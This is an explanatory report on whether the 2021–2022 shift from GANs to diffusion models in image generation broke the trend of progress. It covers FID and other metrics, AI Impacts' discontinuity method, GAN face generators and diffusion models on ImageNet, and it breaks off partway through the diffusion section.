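# Text-to-image generation's shift from GANs to diffusion models in 2021 and 2022, and whether it broke the trend

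## How image generators are scored and what counts as a break in trend

In text-to-image generation, a computer program makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Researchers have built neural networks for this since about 2015, but most people first encountered it in 2022. The AI company OpenAI presented DALL-E 2 that April, Google presented Imagen in May, and Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download and run, followed in August. A user could ask for a sailboat knitted out of blue yarn and within seconds get several pictures that looked like photographs of one.

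The press treated this as a leap. In the Fortune article *Move over, Photoshop*, published on launch day, Kahn (2022) wrote that OpenAI had revolutionised digital image making. In August, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose described pictures of "jaw-dropping realism" in *We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting* and wrote that progress in AI sometimes feels like "the flick of a switch".

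One striking picture can't show a break in trend, because that requires earlier results on the same scale. Most people had none. They compared DALL-E 2 with whatever AI picture they had last seen, perhaps years before, and not with the best research results of 2021. Equally impressive pictures can also differ greatly in how many other images were rejected. For the first DALL-E, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, generated 512 images per caption and had a second model pick the best. Google's Parti, the system in *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), picked from 16. In the Imagen experiments, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, used random samples with no such ranking.

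Judging whether the shift to diffusion models broke the trend requires a metric that stays the same over several years and a rule for how far above the old trend line a new result must be to count as a break.

### Three tasks, three kinds of generator

Much confusion about the record comes from mixing up three tasks. The easiest is generating images of a single subject, such as faces or bedrooms, without any instruction. In class-conditional generation, the program gets a label, usually one of the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In text-to-image generation, it gets a sentence, which may describe something that no training picture shows.

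Scores can't be compared across tasks, or even across datasets within a task. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) reports scores for the same type of generator trained on several datasets. It uses the FID, which measures distance from real images, so lower is better. The scores were 12.5 on celebrity faces, 36.9 on CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures of ten kinds of object) and 57.5 on bedrooms. In text-to-image generation, the first DALL-E came within 2 points of the best earlier system on everyday photographs but trailed the best system by nearly 40 on a dataset of birds. A chart that switches datasets partway can therefore show a sudden jump or drop in scores even if the generators haven't changed.

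Three families of generator appear in these records. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the GAN (generative adversarial network), in which one network turns random noise into images and a second estimates whether each image is real or generated. Training pushes the first network to produce images that the second classifies as real.

An autoregressive image model represents a picture as a sequence of tokens and predicts them one at a time, much as a language model predicts words. The first DALL-E represented each picture as a 32-by-32 grid of 1,024 tokens, each with one of 8,192 possible values.

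A diffusion model trains on images with noise added and learns to remove the noise. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step.

The first DALL-E was autoregressive, but DALL-E 2 and Imagen are diffusion models, so the famous pictures of 2022 coincided with a change of method.

### FID, the main score

A caption such as "a dog on a beach" fits many pictures, so there is no single correct image to compare a generated one with. As *Make-A-Scene* (2022) points out, researchers therefore compare whole distributions of images. The standard measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues proposed in 2017.

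The calculation starts with Inception v3, a network that other researchers had trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Just before it picks a category, this network has boiled an image down to 2,048 numbers, which reflect the image's content better than raw pixels do. The evaluator runs a large set of real images through the network and then a large set of generated ones (Heusel and colleagues used 50,000). Each set becomes a cloud of points. The FID treats each cloud as a Gaussian, a multidimensional bell curve, and measures how far apart the two are:

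$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2\,(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the average of the generated images' numbers and $m_w$ is the average for the real ones, so the first term is the squared distance between the two averages. $C$ and $C_w$ are the covariance matrices, which show how much each number varies from image to image and which numbers vary together. $\mathrm{Tr}$, the trace, adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The second term measures how much the two covariances differ and is zero when they are equal. Two sets with the same average and covariance score 0, and the score has no upper limit.

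The formula is easy to work by hand if each image is described by one number instead of 2,048. Suppose the real images average 10 on this number with a standard deviation of 3, and the generated ones average 8 with a standard deviation of 2. The first term is (8 − 10)² = 4. The second is 4 + 9 − 2√(4 × 9) = 1, which in one dimension is the squared difference between the standard deviations. Adding the two terms gives an FID of 5.

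If the generator's average rises to 9 and its spread stays the same, the FID drops to 1 + 1 = 2. A generator that matches the real average exactly but draws the same picture every time has a standard deviation of 0, so its FID is 0 + 9 = 9, worse than the original generator's. Because the FID combines quality and variety in one number, the FID alone doesn't show which of them changed.

Because the gap between the averages is squared, halving it from 2 to 1 cuts that term by three quarters, from 4 to 1. A five-point fall in the score from 40 therefore isn't obviously the same amount of progress as a five-point fall from 10.

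To check that the score tracks visible damage, Heusel and colleagues added noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls to real face photographs, and the FID rose with each increase in the damage. Even real photographs don't score 0, because two finite samples never match exactly. The Parti paper lists a score of 2.47 for 30,000 photographs picked at random from the training half of MS-COCO, the standard text-to-image test set. FID doesn't fully agree with human judgements of quality, among other faults, but nearly every paper of the period reported it, so it is the natural measure for tracking a trend.

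### Scores for recognisability, captions and taste

The FID had a predecessor. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, proposed the Inception Score, which uses the same kind of classifier differently. A good image should make the classifier confident about one category, and a good set of images should cover many categories. The score is

$$\exp\left(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\Vert\,p(y)\big)\right)$$

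where $p(y \mid x)$ is the classifier's spread of guesses for one image, $p(y)$ is the spread over the whole set, and KL is a standard measure of how much two such spreads differ. It runs from 1 up to the number of categories, as *Ten Years of Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2023) explains, and higher is better. Real images don't enter the calculation at all. A generator that had memorised one perfect picture per category could get the top score.

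Neither of these figures depends on the prompt. The random photographs that scored 2.47 don't illustrate any particular caption, and they still beat every generator in the Parti comparison. To measure how well an image matches its text, researchers use the CLIP score. It is based on CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that turns images and captions into vectors, with matching pairs pointing in similar directions. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, sets any negative value to zero and multiplies by 2.5, so a cosine of 0.3 gives 0.75. The cosines Hessel and colleagues saw ran from about 0 to about 0.4, and they chose 2.5 to spread the scores over most of the range from 0 to 1. They built the score to grade captions written for existing photographs, and image researchers then used it to grade images made from captions. Saharia and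 colleagues warn that CLIP is ineffective at counting, so a picture of three dogs may score well on a prompt for five.

The remaining option is to ask people to judge the images. For Imagen, raters saw a generated image beside a real one and chose which looked more real. The human preference rate is the share of votes for the generated image, and 50% would mean raters could not tell the two apart. In a separate test of prompt fidelity, raters judged whether a caption described an image accurately, with "yes", "somewhat" and "no" scored as 100, 50 and 0. Other papers compared models with each other. For Parti, five people compared each pair of images, and the majority vote decided the result.

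Human votes come closest to what the public noticed in 2022, but they make a poor time series because a preference rate depends on the opponent. The first DALL-E won 90.0% of the votes on realism against DF-GAN, an earlier system. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page gives the newer model 88.8% on photorealism against the first DALL-E. Plotting these figures as a trend requires assumptions about how preferences carry over from one pair of models to another. Salimans and colleagues found that raters' verdicts also varied with the task's set-up and their motivation, and changed drastically once raters got feedback on their mistakes, because they learned to spot the flaws.

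### Zero-shot and COCO-trained scores

The standard dataset for text-to-image models is MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. The 2014 version has about 82,000 training images and 40,000 validation images, with captions averaging ten or eleven words. Before 2021, researchers generally trained a model on the training set and tested it on captions from the validation set. Ramesh and colleagues changed this practice with the first DALL-E. They trained it on 250 million image-text pairs, mostly from the web, and then tested it zero-shot on MS-COCO, meaning without training it on that dataset's captions.

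The same method can get very different FID scores depending on whether it was trained on COCO or tested zero-shot. *LAFITE* (2021) tests a GAN in both settings, and a table by Saharia and colleagues lists its FID as 8.12 when trained on COCO and 26.94 zero-shot. Parti's FID fell from 7.23 to 3.22 after extra training on MS-COCO.

*Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* helps to explain the gap with a baseline that retrieves the best-matching existing photograph for each caption instead of generating an image. Its FID was 6.82 when it searched the MS-COCO training photographs and 17.97 when it searched Parti's own, far larger training collection. Every output was an existing picture in both cases, so the difference came mainly from how closely each collection resembled MS-COCO in its subjects, framing and general look. A COCO-trained model learns that look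 during training, whereas a zero-shot model learns it only to the extent that its training data happens to resemble MS-COCO.

Some papers still report zero-shot FID. *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (2026) repeats the complaint that the test favours training data whose pictures and captions resemble MS-COCO. Most of the training captions for the paper's model averaged 100 tokens, against 17 for MS-COCO, and part of its image data was stylised art.

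The label "zero-shot" isn't perfectly accurate either. Ramesh and colleagues found that DALL-E's training data contained about 21% of the MS-COCO validation images, though none of the captions. Excluding those images from the test did not significantly change the scores.

MS-COCO scores form two trends that have to be kept separate, one for models trained on the dataset and one for zero-shot models. A single line from COCO-trained GANs to zero-shot diffusion models understates the progress, because the zero-shot test is harder.

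### Measuring a break in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, has a method for deciding when progress in any kind of technology, from bridges to explosives, counts as abrupt. It defines a discontinuity as progress far above what one would expect from the past trend, and measures its size in years ahead of that trend.

In AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researcher first chooses a metric. For each new result, the researcher decides whether the curve so far looks linear or exponential, then estimates the earlier rate of progress as an average between two past data points. The researcher then calculates how many years the new progress would have taken at that rate and subtracts the years that actually passed since the last data point.

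In AI Impacts' example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Subtracting the elapsed time keeps delayed progress from counting as a discontinuity. If a metric stays flat for a century and then makes a century's expected progress at once, the discontinuity is zero.

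A result of 10 to 100 years is a moderate discontinuity, and one of 100 years or more is large. A result with fewer than two earlier data points doesn't qualify, since there is no trend to compare it with. Noisy or sparse data will produce apparent jumps by chance, so a researcher also judges whether the new point clearly departs from a well-established trend. If it does, AI Impacts calls the discontinuity robust.

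Deciding what counts as a break in trend takes a good deal of judgement, most of all about the shape of the curve. The *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which steepens faster.

The choice of scale matters even more for a score like the FID, which can't fall below zero. If a score of 10 has been falling by 2 points a year, only five years of linear progress remain. Even a perfect score one year later would be a discontinuity of just 4 years, short of the 10-year threshold. If progress is counted in halvings instead, there is always room for a bigger jump. With AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition for labelling photographs, AI Impacts faced a similar problem. It checked the error rate, its logarithm and its inverse, and found no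 discontinuity of more than 10 years on any of them, though it had only two earlier years of competition results.

The thresholds also come from records that span decades or centuries. GANs were eight years old in 2022, so a ten-year discontinuity in their field would have required a single jump larger than all the progress the field had made. A jump equal to two or three years of progress could be important and still not count as a discontinuity.

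### How often breaks happen

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) applies the method to 38 historical trends. Twenty of them contained at least one discontinuity of ten years or more. Twelve of the 38 (32%) contained one that was both large and robust, and ten events account for all of the large, robust discontinuities. The first transatlantic telegraph cable put the speed of a short message about 2,085 years ahead of trend, and nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead in energy per weight of explosive.

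AI Impacts found breaks in a third of trends, but it had looked for likely candidates, partly by searching Google Images for abrupt graphs, and it describes its rates as a loose upper bound. About 1.4% of the new results in its data were large, robust discontinuities. Neither of the two AI records in the set, AlexNet's and the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, had a discontinuity of even ten years. Based on this evidence, it is reasonable to start by guessing that any particular advance was not a large break, however dramatic it looked, though two AI records are not many to go on.

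### A step, a faster rate, or a steep curve

Advances that look sudden can follow quite different patterns. If the earlier metric, which stands at 600 and gains 2 units a year, is now measured every year, a one-time step would take it to 800, followed by 802, 804 and 806. It would return to its old pace but stay about a century ahead of its old trend.

A lasting change of rate may involve no such jump. Suppose the metric starts to gain 20 units a year, reaching 620, 640 and then 660. The first new point represents ten years of progress at the old rate, made in one year. That is a discontinuity of 9 years, which is below the threshold, and the second point also falls below it. By the third point, AI Impacts' method generally switches to a new, faster trend and measures against that. The method therefore records no discontinuity above the threshold, even though progress has become ten times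 as fast, which over a few decades matters far more than the step.

Land speed records followed a similar pattern. The rate of progress rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, but the series shows no discontinuity of more than ten years when measured against a single linear trend. A jump and a change in rate often occur together. A superconductor discovered in 1987 was 140 years ahead of the trend in maximum superconducting temperature, and the rate of progress afterwards rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year.

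Progress that has been fast all along can look like a break in trend. A metric that starts at 100 and grows by 30% every year gains 30 units in its first year and 318 in its tenth. Someone who starts watching in the tenth year sees a sudden jump, although the growth rate never changed.

The size of a discontinuity also depends on how often people check the metric. If they had checked the metric that sped up to 20 units a year only every five years, the first new reading would have been 700. That is 50 years of progress at the old rate in 5 years, so the method would have recorded a 45-year discontinuity, even though the underlying progress was the same. Many people who tried DALL-E 2 in 2022 had likewise checked on image generators only at long intervals, so steady but rapid improvement would have looked to them like a jump.

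## GAN photorealism on faces and other narrow subjects, 2014–2020

Before 2022, many people knew AI images mainly as fake faces. The website thispersondoesnotexist.com shows a new one each time the page reloads. Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, describe a 17-year-old student who, shortly before the 2020 election, used one of the site's faces for a made-up US congressional candidate, whose account Twitter verified.

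By 2020, people could barely tell the best GAN-generated faces from photographs. Getting there took about five years of work on a very narrow kind of picture.

### How a GAN trains

Of a GAN's two networks, the one that makes images is the generator, $G$, and the one that judges them is the discriminator, $D$. $G(z)$ stands for the image made from random numbers $z$, and $D(x)$ for the estimated probability that image $x$ is real. Goodfellow and colleagues trained both networks on a single objective:

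$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

The first term is an average over real images and the second an average over generated ones. The discriminator learns to raise the total by giving real images high probabilities and generated ones low probabilities. The generator learns to lower it, but can affect only the second term. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes this as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

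Training alternates between the two networks. The discriminator receives a batch of real images and a batch of fakes, and its parameters are adjusted to separate them better. Then the generator makes a new batch, and its parameters are adjusted so that the discriminator rates its images as more likely to be real. The calculation for this adjustment shows in which direction to change each pixel to make the image look more real, which is more information than a pass or fail.

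In theory this ends well. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is how common an image is among the real ones and $p_g$ how common it is among the fakes. An image three times as common in the real set gets 0.75. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator does best when the two distributions are identical and the discriminator answers ½ for everything. But their proof that training gets there assumes networks that can represent anything and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. Real training satisfies neither condition.

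Early in training, the generator's fakes are so bad that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. The generator's term is almost flat in that range, so it gives little guidance. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore had the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead. When the discriminator gives a fake a 1% chance of being real, this version's gradient is 99 times as large.

A worse problem is that the generator can drop part of the data. If it trains too long against an unchanged discriminator, it may find an image that this discriminator accepts as real and produce it for nearly every random input. Researchers call this mode collapse. In milder forms, the generator leaves out only some kinds of images, such as people in hats. Its loss doesn't penalize this directly, because the loss is calculated only on the images it makes. The loss rises only once the discriminator has learned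 that bareheaded faces are more common in generated images than in real ones.

Collapse can also be sudden. Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017) saw it happen within about a dozen training steps in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, typically after the discriminator overshot and the signals in both networks began to escalate. High resolution made the problem worse because fine detail makes fakes easier to spot, and large images take up more memory, so fewer examples fit in each step.

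### From the first GAN to StyleGAN2

The 2014 GAN produced handwritten digits, 32-by-32-pixel objects and small grey faces like those in the Toronto Face Database. The FID didn't exist yet, so Goodfellow and colleagues estimated how probable the test images were under their model, a method they considered unreliable for images. The GAN scored 2,057 on faces, behind an older kind of network that scored 2,110. Goodfellow and colleagues did not claim that its pictures were better than those from existing methods.

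*Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) introduced DCGAN, which made training stable enough to be useful. Earlier attempts to build GANs from convolutional networks, the standard type for image recognition, had mostly failed. Radford and colleagues tried many designs and found a set of rules that worked on several datasets. The most important was batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network at each step. Without it, deep generators tended to collapse to a single output. Applying it to every layer made the images oscillate, so the team left it out of the generator's last layer and the discriminator's first.

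DCGAN's generator turned 100 random numbers into a 64-by-64-pixel image. To generate faces, Radford and colleagues trained it on about 350,000 crops that a face detector had cut from web photographs. Their 2015 paper has no FID score because the metric wasn't introduced until 2017.

Two years later, Karras and colleagues, mostly at the chipmaker Nvidia, reached 1024 by 1024 pixels, 256 times as many as DCGAN. They began with 4-by-4 images and repeatedly doubled the resolution, fading in new layers in both networks each time. This let the networks learn the overall layout of a face before details such as pores and hair. It also cut the measured distance between small patches of real and generated images from 9.28 to 4.28 at 128 by 128 pixels. The method was still fragile. When Karras and colleagues reduced the batch from 64 images to 16 to save memory, the distance rose to 46.23, and it took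 several more changes to bring it down to 3.56.

"Progressive Growing of GANs" (2017) also introduced CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity portraits at 1024×1024 pixels, because the model needed sharper training pictures. The model's FID on this set was 7.30. The paper said there was still "a long way to true photorealism", but that it might be within reach for these faces.

StyleGAN changed how random numbers enter the generator. In *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), Karras, Laine and Aila passed them through a separate small network, whose output adjusted every layer of the generator. Early layers control pose and face shape, and late ones control colour and fine texture. Each layer also received fresh noise for details such as the placement of individual hairs. Older generators had to derive this randomness from their one input, which often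 left repeating patterns.

StyleGAN was introduced with a new dataset, FFHQ, which has 70,000 faces from Flickr and is more varied in age, ethnicity and background than CelebA-HQ. The FID on FFHQ fell from 8.04 with the 2017 method to 4.40 with StyleGAN. Most of that fall came from better resizing, longer training, a different loss function and other tuning, which had brought the score down to 5.25 before the new design was added.

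StyleGAN2 largely fixed flaws in StyleGAN. StyleGAN's pictures often contained blobs that looked like water droplets. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) traced the blobs to a normalisation step that erased information about the relative strength of signals, and replacing that step removed them. Progressive growing caused another flaw, in which a face's teeth could stay aligned with the camera as the face turned. They replaced progressive growing with networks that shift from coarse to fine detail without being rebuilt during training.

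StyleGAN2 improved on StyleGAN's FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, from 4.40 to 2.84 on the FFHQ face dataset. Removing StyleGAN's droplet-shaped artifacts accounted for only 0.01 of the improvement. New network designs lowered the FID from 4.34 to 3.31, and larger networks lowered it to 2.84.

### Whether people could tell

In *HYPE*, Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) set out to replace improvised human ratings with a standard test. For each model, they hired 30 people online who had correctly classified at least 65% of the real images and 65% of the fake ones in a screening test. Each person then judged 50 real and 50 generated images with no time limit and earned two cents per correct answer. A model's score is the percentage of wrong answers, so 50% is what random guessing would produce.

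On celebrity faces of 64 by 64 pixels, WGAN-GP and BEGAN, two GANs from early 2017, scored 3.8% and 10.0%. Progressive growing scored 40.3% and StyleGAN 50.7%. In a timed version, people needed about 0.44 seconds to tell StyleGAN's faces from real ones, but only a tenth of a second, the shortest exposure, for the two older models' faces.

The 50.7% overstates StyleGAN's realism, because tiny pictures hide flaws and make even photographs look doubtful. People called 39.3% of the real faces fake. On full-size FFHQ faces, StyleGAN scored only 27.6% with the truncation trick, which keeps the random inputs close to the average face and so gives up variety for quality, and 19.0% without it. Truncation worsened the FID, however, from 4.4 to 13.8.

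StyleGAN2 did far better in Nightingale and Farid's study, which matched 400 of its faces, varied in gender, age and race, with similar real faces from FFHQ. In the first experiment, 315 people each saw 128 faces one at a time, half of them real, and judged 48.2% correctly. A second group of 219 people, who learned about typical flaws and got feedback after every face, reached 59.0%. According to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces*, a third group of 223 rated the synthetic faces 7.7% more trustworthy on average than the real ones.

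Better images don't account for the whole difference between StyleGAN's 27.6% error rate and StyleGAN2's 51.8%, because the two studies used different methods. Zhou and colleagues screened their judges and chose images at random, while Nightingale and Farid did not screen judges in this way and selected the faces. According to The Decoder, Nightingale and Farid preferred images with largely uniform backgrounds, and GANs often make mistakes in backgrounds. Still, their judges who received training and feedback were wrong 41% of the time, so it seems likely that the images did improve.

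GAN faces have remained hard to detect. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested people on faces from StyleGAN3, the next version. Without training, ordinary participants spotted only about 30% of the fakes, and people with exceptional face-recognition ability spotted 41%. The pictures were again selected to show one person, roughly facing the camera, with no hat, glasses or hand over the face.

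### Steady gains, with one possible jump

The table gives scores that can be compared directly. The figures for progressive growing come from the StyleGAN paper, which measured both methods the same way, so progressive growing's CelebA-HQ score differs slightly from the original 7.30.

| Generator | Paper | Image size | FID, CelebA-HQ | FID, FFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | Nov 2015 | 64 × 64 | – | – |
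| Progressive growing | Oct 2017 | 1024 × 1024 | 7.79 | 8.04 |
| StyleGAN | Dec 2018 | 1024 × 1024 | 5.17 | 4.40 |
| StyleGAN2 | Dec 2019 | 1024 × 1024 | – | 2.84 |

On FFHQ, the score fell by 45% in the 14 months to StyleGAN and by 35% in the next 12 months, to StyleGAN2. Only StyleGAN2 has the two earlier data points that AI Impacts' method requires, and it falls slightly behind the trend. Its year of progress equals six months at the earlier rate if the trend is linear, or about ten months if it is exponential.

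Progressive growing is the best candidate for a jump. The share of wrong answers on small faces was at most 10.0% for WGAN-GP and BEGAN, which appeared in spring 2017, and 40.3% for progressive growing that October. Zhou and colleagues also measured a fall in FID, from 43.6 for WGAN-GP to 2.5 for progressive growing. But the two earlier models came out within about a month of each other, so they don't establish a rate of progress that could be used to express the jump in years.

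The leap in resolution is also less abrupt than it looks. It came partly from a new supply of large training images in 2017, since nearly all the public datasets GAN researchers had used before were limited to 480 by 480 pixels or less. Another GAN, trained on a different dataset, had already generated megapixel images that year, though they were less varied and less convincing.

So faces improved in 2015, 2017, 2018 and 2019, with the largest visible step probably in 2017, almost five years before DALL-E 2.

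### Why faces were a special case

Preparing the face datasets removed most of the difficulty of generating faces. To build CelebA-HQ, Karras and colleagues located the eyes and mouth in each photograph, then rotated, scaled and cropped it so that the face was always in the same position. They ranked all 202,599 results by image quality and kept the top 30,000. FFHQ's images are also aligned and cropped. A generator trained on such data can learn to place eyes in a particular part of the frame, and it doesn't have to handle variation in the number of people or where they stand.

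In an ordinary scene, those choices multiply. If each of five objects on a desk could be in any of ten places, there would be about 100,000 layouts, before counting differences in shape, rotation or which objects block others from view. Dropping part of the data also does more damage when the data is so much more varied.

Even a single subject was harder to generate when its pose and framing varied. StyleGAN's FID on cats was 8.53, nearly twice its score on FFHQ, which Karras and colleagues attributed to the variation in poses, zoom levels and backgrounds. StyleGAN2 reduced it only to 6.93. FID scores are only loosely comparable between datasets, and bedrooms scored a good 2.65, but no single network could generate all of these subjects. For their 2017 paper, the team trained a separate network for each of 30 categories.

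The gap is clearer in tests with human judges. Zhou and colleagues also tested BigGAN, a large GAN trained on ImageNet's many categories, at 128 by 128 pixels. Its images of lemons and Samoyed dogs fooled people about 20% of the time, compared with 7% for French horns and about 2% for baseball players, with their limbs, equipment and surroundings. Fuller scenes seem to have stayed easier to identify as synthetic long afterwards. *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites a study of 50,444 people who correctly identified 76% of synthetic pictures from newer systems such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. That set included full-length figures and groups as well as portraits.

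The face generators also took no instructions. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* points out that StyleGAN2, as used in the earlier face studies, gave researchers no way to specify what a face should look like. Radford and colleagues could change a face's pose or features by adding and subtracting the random inputs, and StyleGAN could combine the pose of one face with the colouring of another, but the result was always another face. GANs that took captions were separate systems and produced much less realistic images.

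People who knew only the fake faces might therefore have assumed in 2020 that AI could already draw a convincing street or kitchen. Others might have thought that image generators worked only on faces. They would have found DALL-E 2 especially startling, though image generators had by then been producing photorealistic faces for more than two years.

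## How diffusion models overtook GANs on ImageNet, 2020–2021

Each face generator could draw only one kind of subject. On ImageNet, a single network has to draw volcanoes, violins and golden retrievers, so the dataset became the main test of whether a method could handle variety. GANs held the best scores until 2021, when diffusion models passed them. The models are given only a category label, so the scores don't measure how closely an image follows a written prompt. But DALL-E 2 and Imagen are also diffusion models, and ImageNet was the first varied dataset on which diffusion models beat GANs.

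Researchers shrink ImageNet photographs to squares 64, 128, 256 or 512 pixels wide before training, and each size has its own record score. Diffusion models took the lead at different times and by different margins, depending on the size.

### GANs on ImageNet, 2016–2019

AC-GAN, which dates from 2016 and predates the FID, had an Inception Score of 28.5 at 128 pixels, where higher is better. SNGAN-projection, from early 2018, raised that to 36.8 and had an FID of 27.62. *Self-Attention Generative Adversarial Networks* (Zhang, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) lists these scores and reports that the GANs generated oceans and skies well, but their dogs often had realistic fur without clearly separate feet.

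The SAGAN paper argued that distant parts of generated images don't fit together because convolutional layers calculate each patch from its immediate surroundings. SAGAN adds self-attention, which lets the features at each location draw on those at every other location. In May 2018 it reached an FID of 18.65, compared with 22.96 for the same network without self-attention. About half of its improvement over SNGAN-projection therefore came from other changes, mainly ones that made training more stable.

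BigGAN followed that September. In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2019) trained GANs at a larger scale than anyone had tried before. When they revised the paper, they added a deeper version, BigGAN-deep, which scored 5.7 at 128 pixels, 69% below SAGAN's score from less than a year earlier.

BigGAN also made the truncation trick popular. *LOGAN* (Wu, Donahue and colleagues, 2019) shows how much it can reduce variety. With light truncation, BigGAN-deep had an FID of 5.04 and an Inception Score of 126.8. Heavy truncation more than doubled the Inception Score to 259.4, because nearly every image was a clear example of its category, but the FID rose to 27.97.

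The record at 256 and 512 pixels then stood for more than two years. When Dhariwal and Nichol published *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* in May 2021, they still treated BigGAN-deep as the model to beat. At 128 pixels, however, GANs had kept improving. In December 2019, Wu and colleagues at DeepMind brought the FID down to 3.36 with a training method called LOGAN, without changing BigGAN-deep's architecture. LOGAN first adjusts the generator's random input in the direction that raises the discriminator's rating, then trains both networks on the resulting image. Wu and colleagues' own rerun of BigGAN-deep scored 4.92, so LOGAN lowered the FID by about a third. It might well have beaten BigGAN-deep at 256 pixels too, so the lack of progress there is weak evidence that GANs had reached a limit.

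### How a diffusion model learns and draws

The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, whose model goes by the initials DDPM. It begins by ruining photographs. Each of 1,000 steps shrinks the pixel values slightly towards zero and adds a little random noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after step $t$, and $\epsilon$ is noise drawn from a standard bell curve, separately for every pixel. The amount of noise, $\beta_t$, rises from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. Adding bell-curve noise many times gives the same distribution as adding a larger amount once, so there is a shortcut from the original photograph $x_0$ to any step:

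$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of all the factors $(1-\beta)$ up to step $t$. At step 207, $\bar\alpha_t$ is about 0.64, so the image is 0.8 times the photograph plus 0.6 times the noise. At step 1,000 the photograph's weight has dropped to about 0.006, and what remains is practically pure noise.

In training, the network gets a noisy image and the step number, and has to predict the noise. The loss is the squared error:

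$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction. Take one pixel, on a scale where −1 is black and 1 is white. Its true value is 0.7, and the noise happens to be −0.6. At step 207 the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.6 × (−0.6) = 0.20. If the network predicts noise of −0.5, its squared error on this pixel is 0.01. Training repeats this with random photographs, random steps and fresh noise.

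Training a diffusion model is a much more ordinary problem than training a GAN, because there is no second network to keep in balance and the target doesn't shift during training. The loss also covers every photograph in the dataset, so a network that can't denoise people in hats gets a worse loss whenever a hat appears.

A network that can predict the noise can also estimate the clean image, by subtracting the predicted noise and rescaling. So why not draw a picture in one jump? From nearly pure noise, thousands of different photographs are possible, and the prediction with the lowest squared error is an average of them all, which is a blur. The sampler therefore removes only a small part of the predicted noise, then runs the network again on the slightly cleaner result:

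$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - c_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}} + \sigma_t z$$

The factor $c_t$, equal to $\beta_t/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, sets how much of the predicted noise the step removes. The last term adds fresh noise $z$, of size $\sigma_t$, at every step except the final one. Early steps determine the rough layout, and later ones fill in detail that fits it. DDPM is slower than a GAN because it runs its network 1,000 times per picture, while a GAN runs its generator once.

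### From a 2015 idea to Improved DDPM

Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced diffusion models in 2015, using ideas from nonequilibrium thermodynamics, the physics of systems that are still changing. In 2020, Ho and colleagues wrote that they still knew of no demonstration that diffusion models could generate high-quality images.

In 2019, Song and Ermon had reached a similar method by different reasoning. They trained a network to estimate the gradient of the log probability density, which is the direction in which to change a noisy image to make it more probable. Their sampler followed this gradient in small steps while adding noise, and had an FID of 25.32 on CIFAR-10. Ho and colleagues then showed that the two methods are closely equivalent. The noise that a diffusion network predicts, rescaled and with its sign flipped, is an estimate of Song and Ermon's gradient. Guidance, the technique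 that later put diffusion models ahead of GANs on ImageNet, depends on this relationship.

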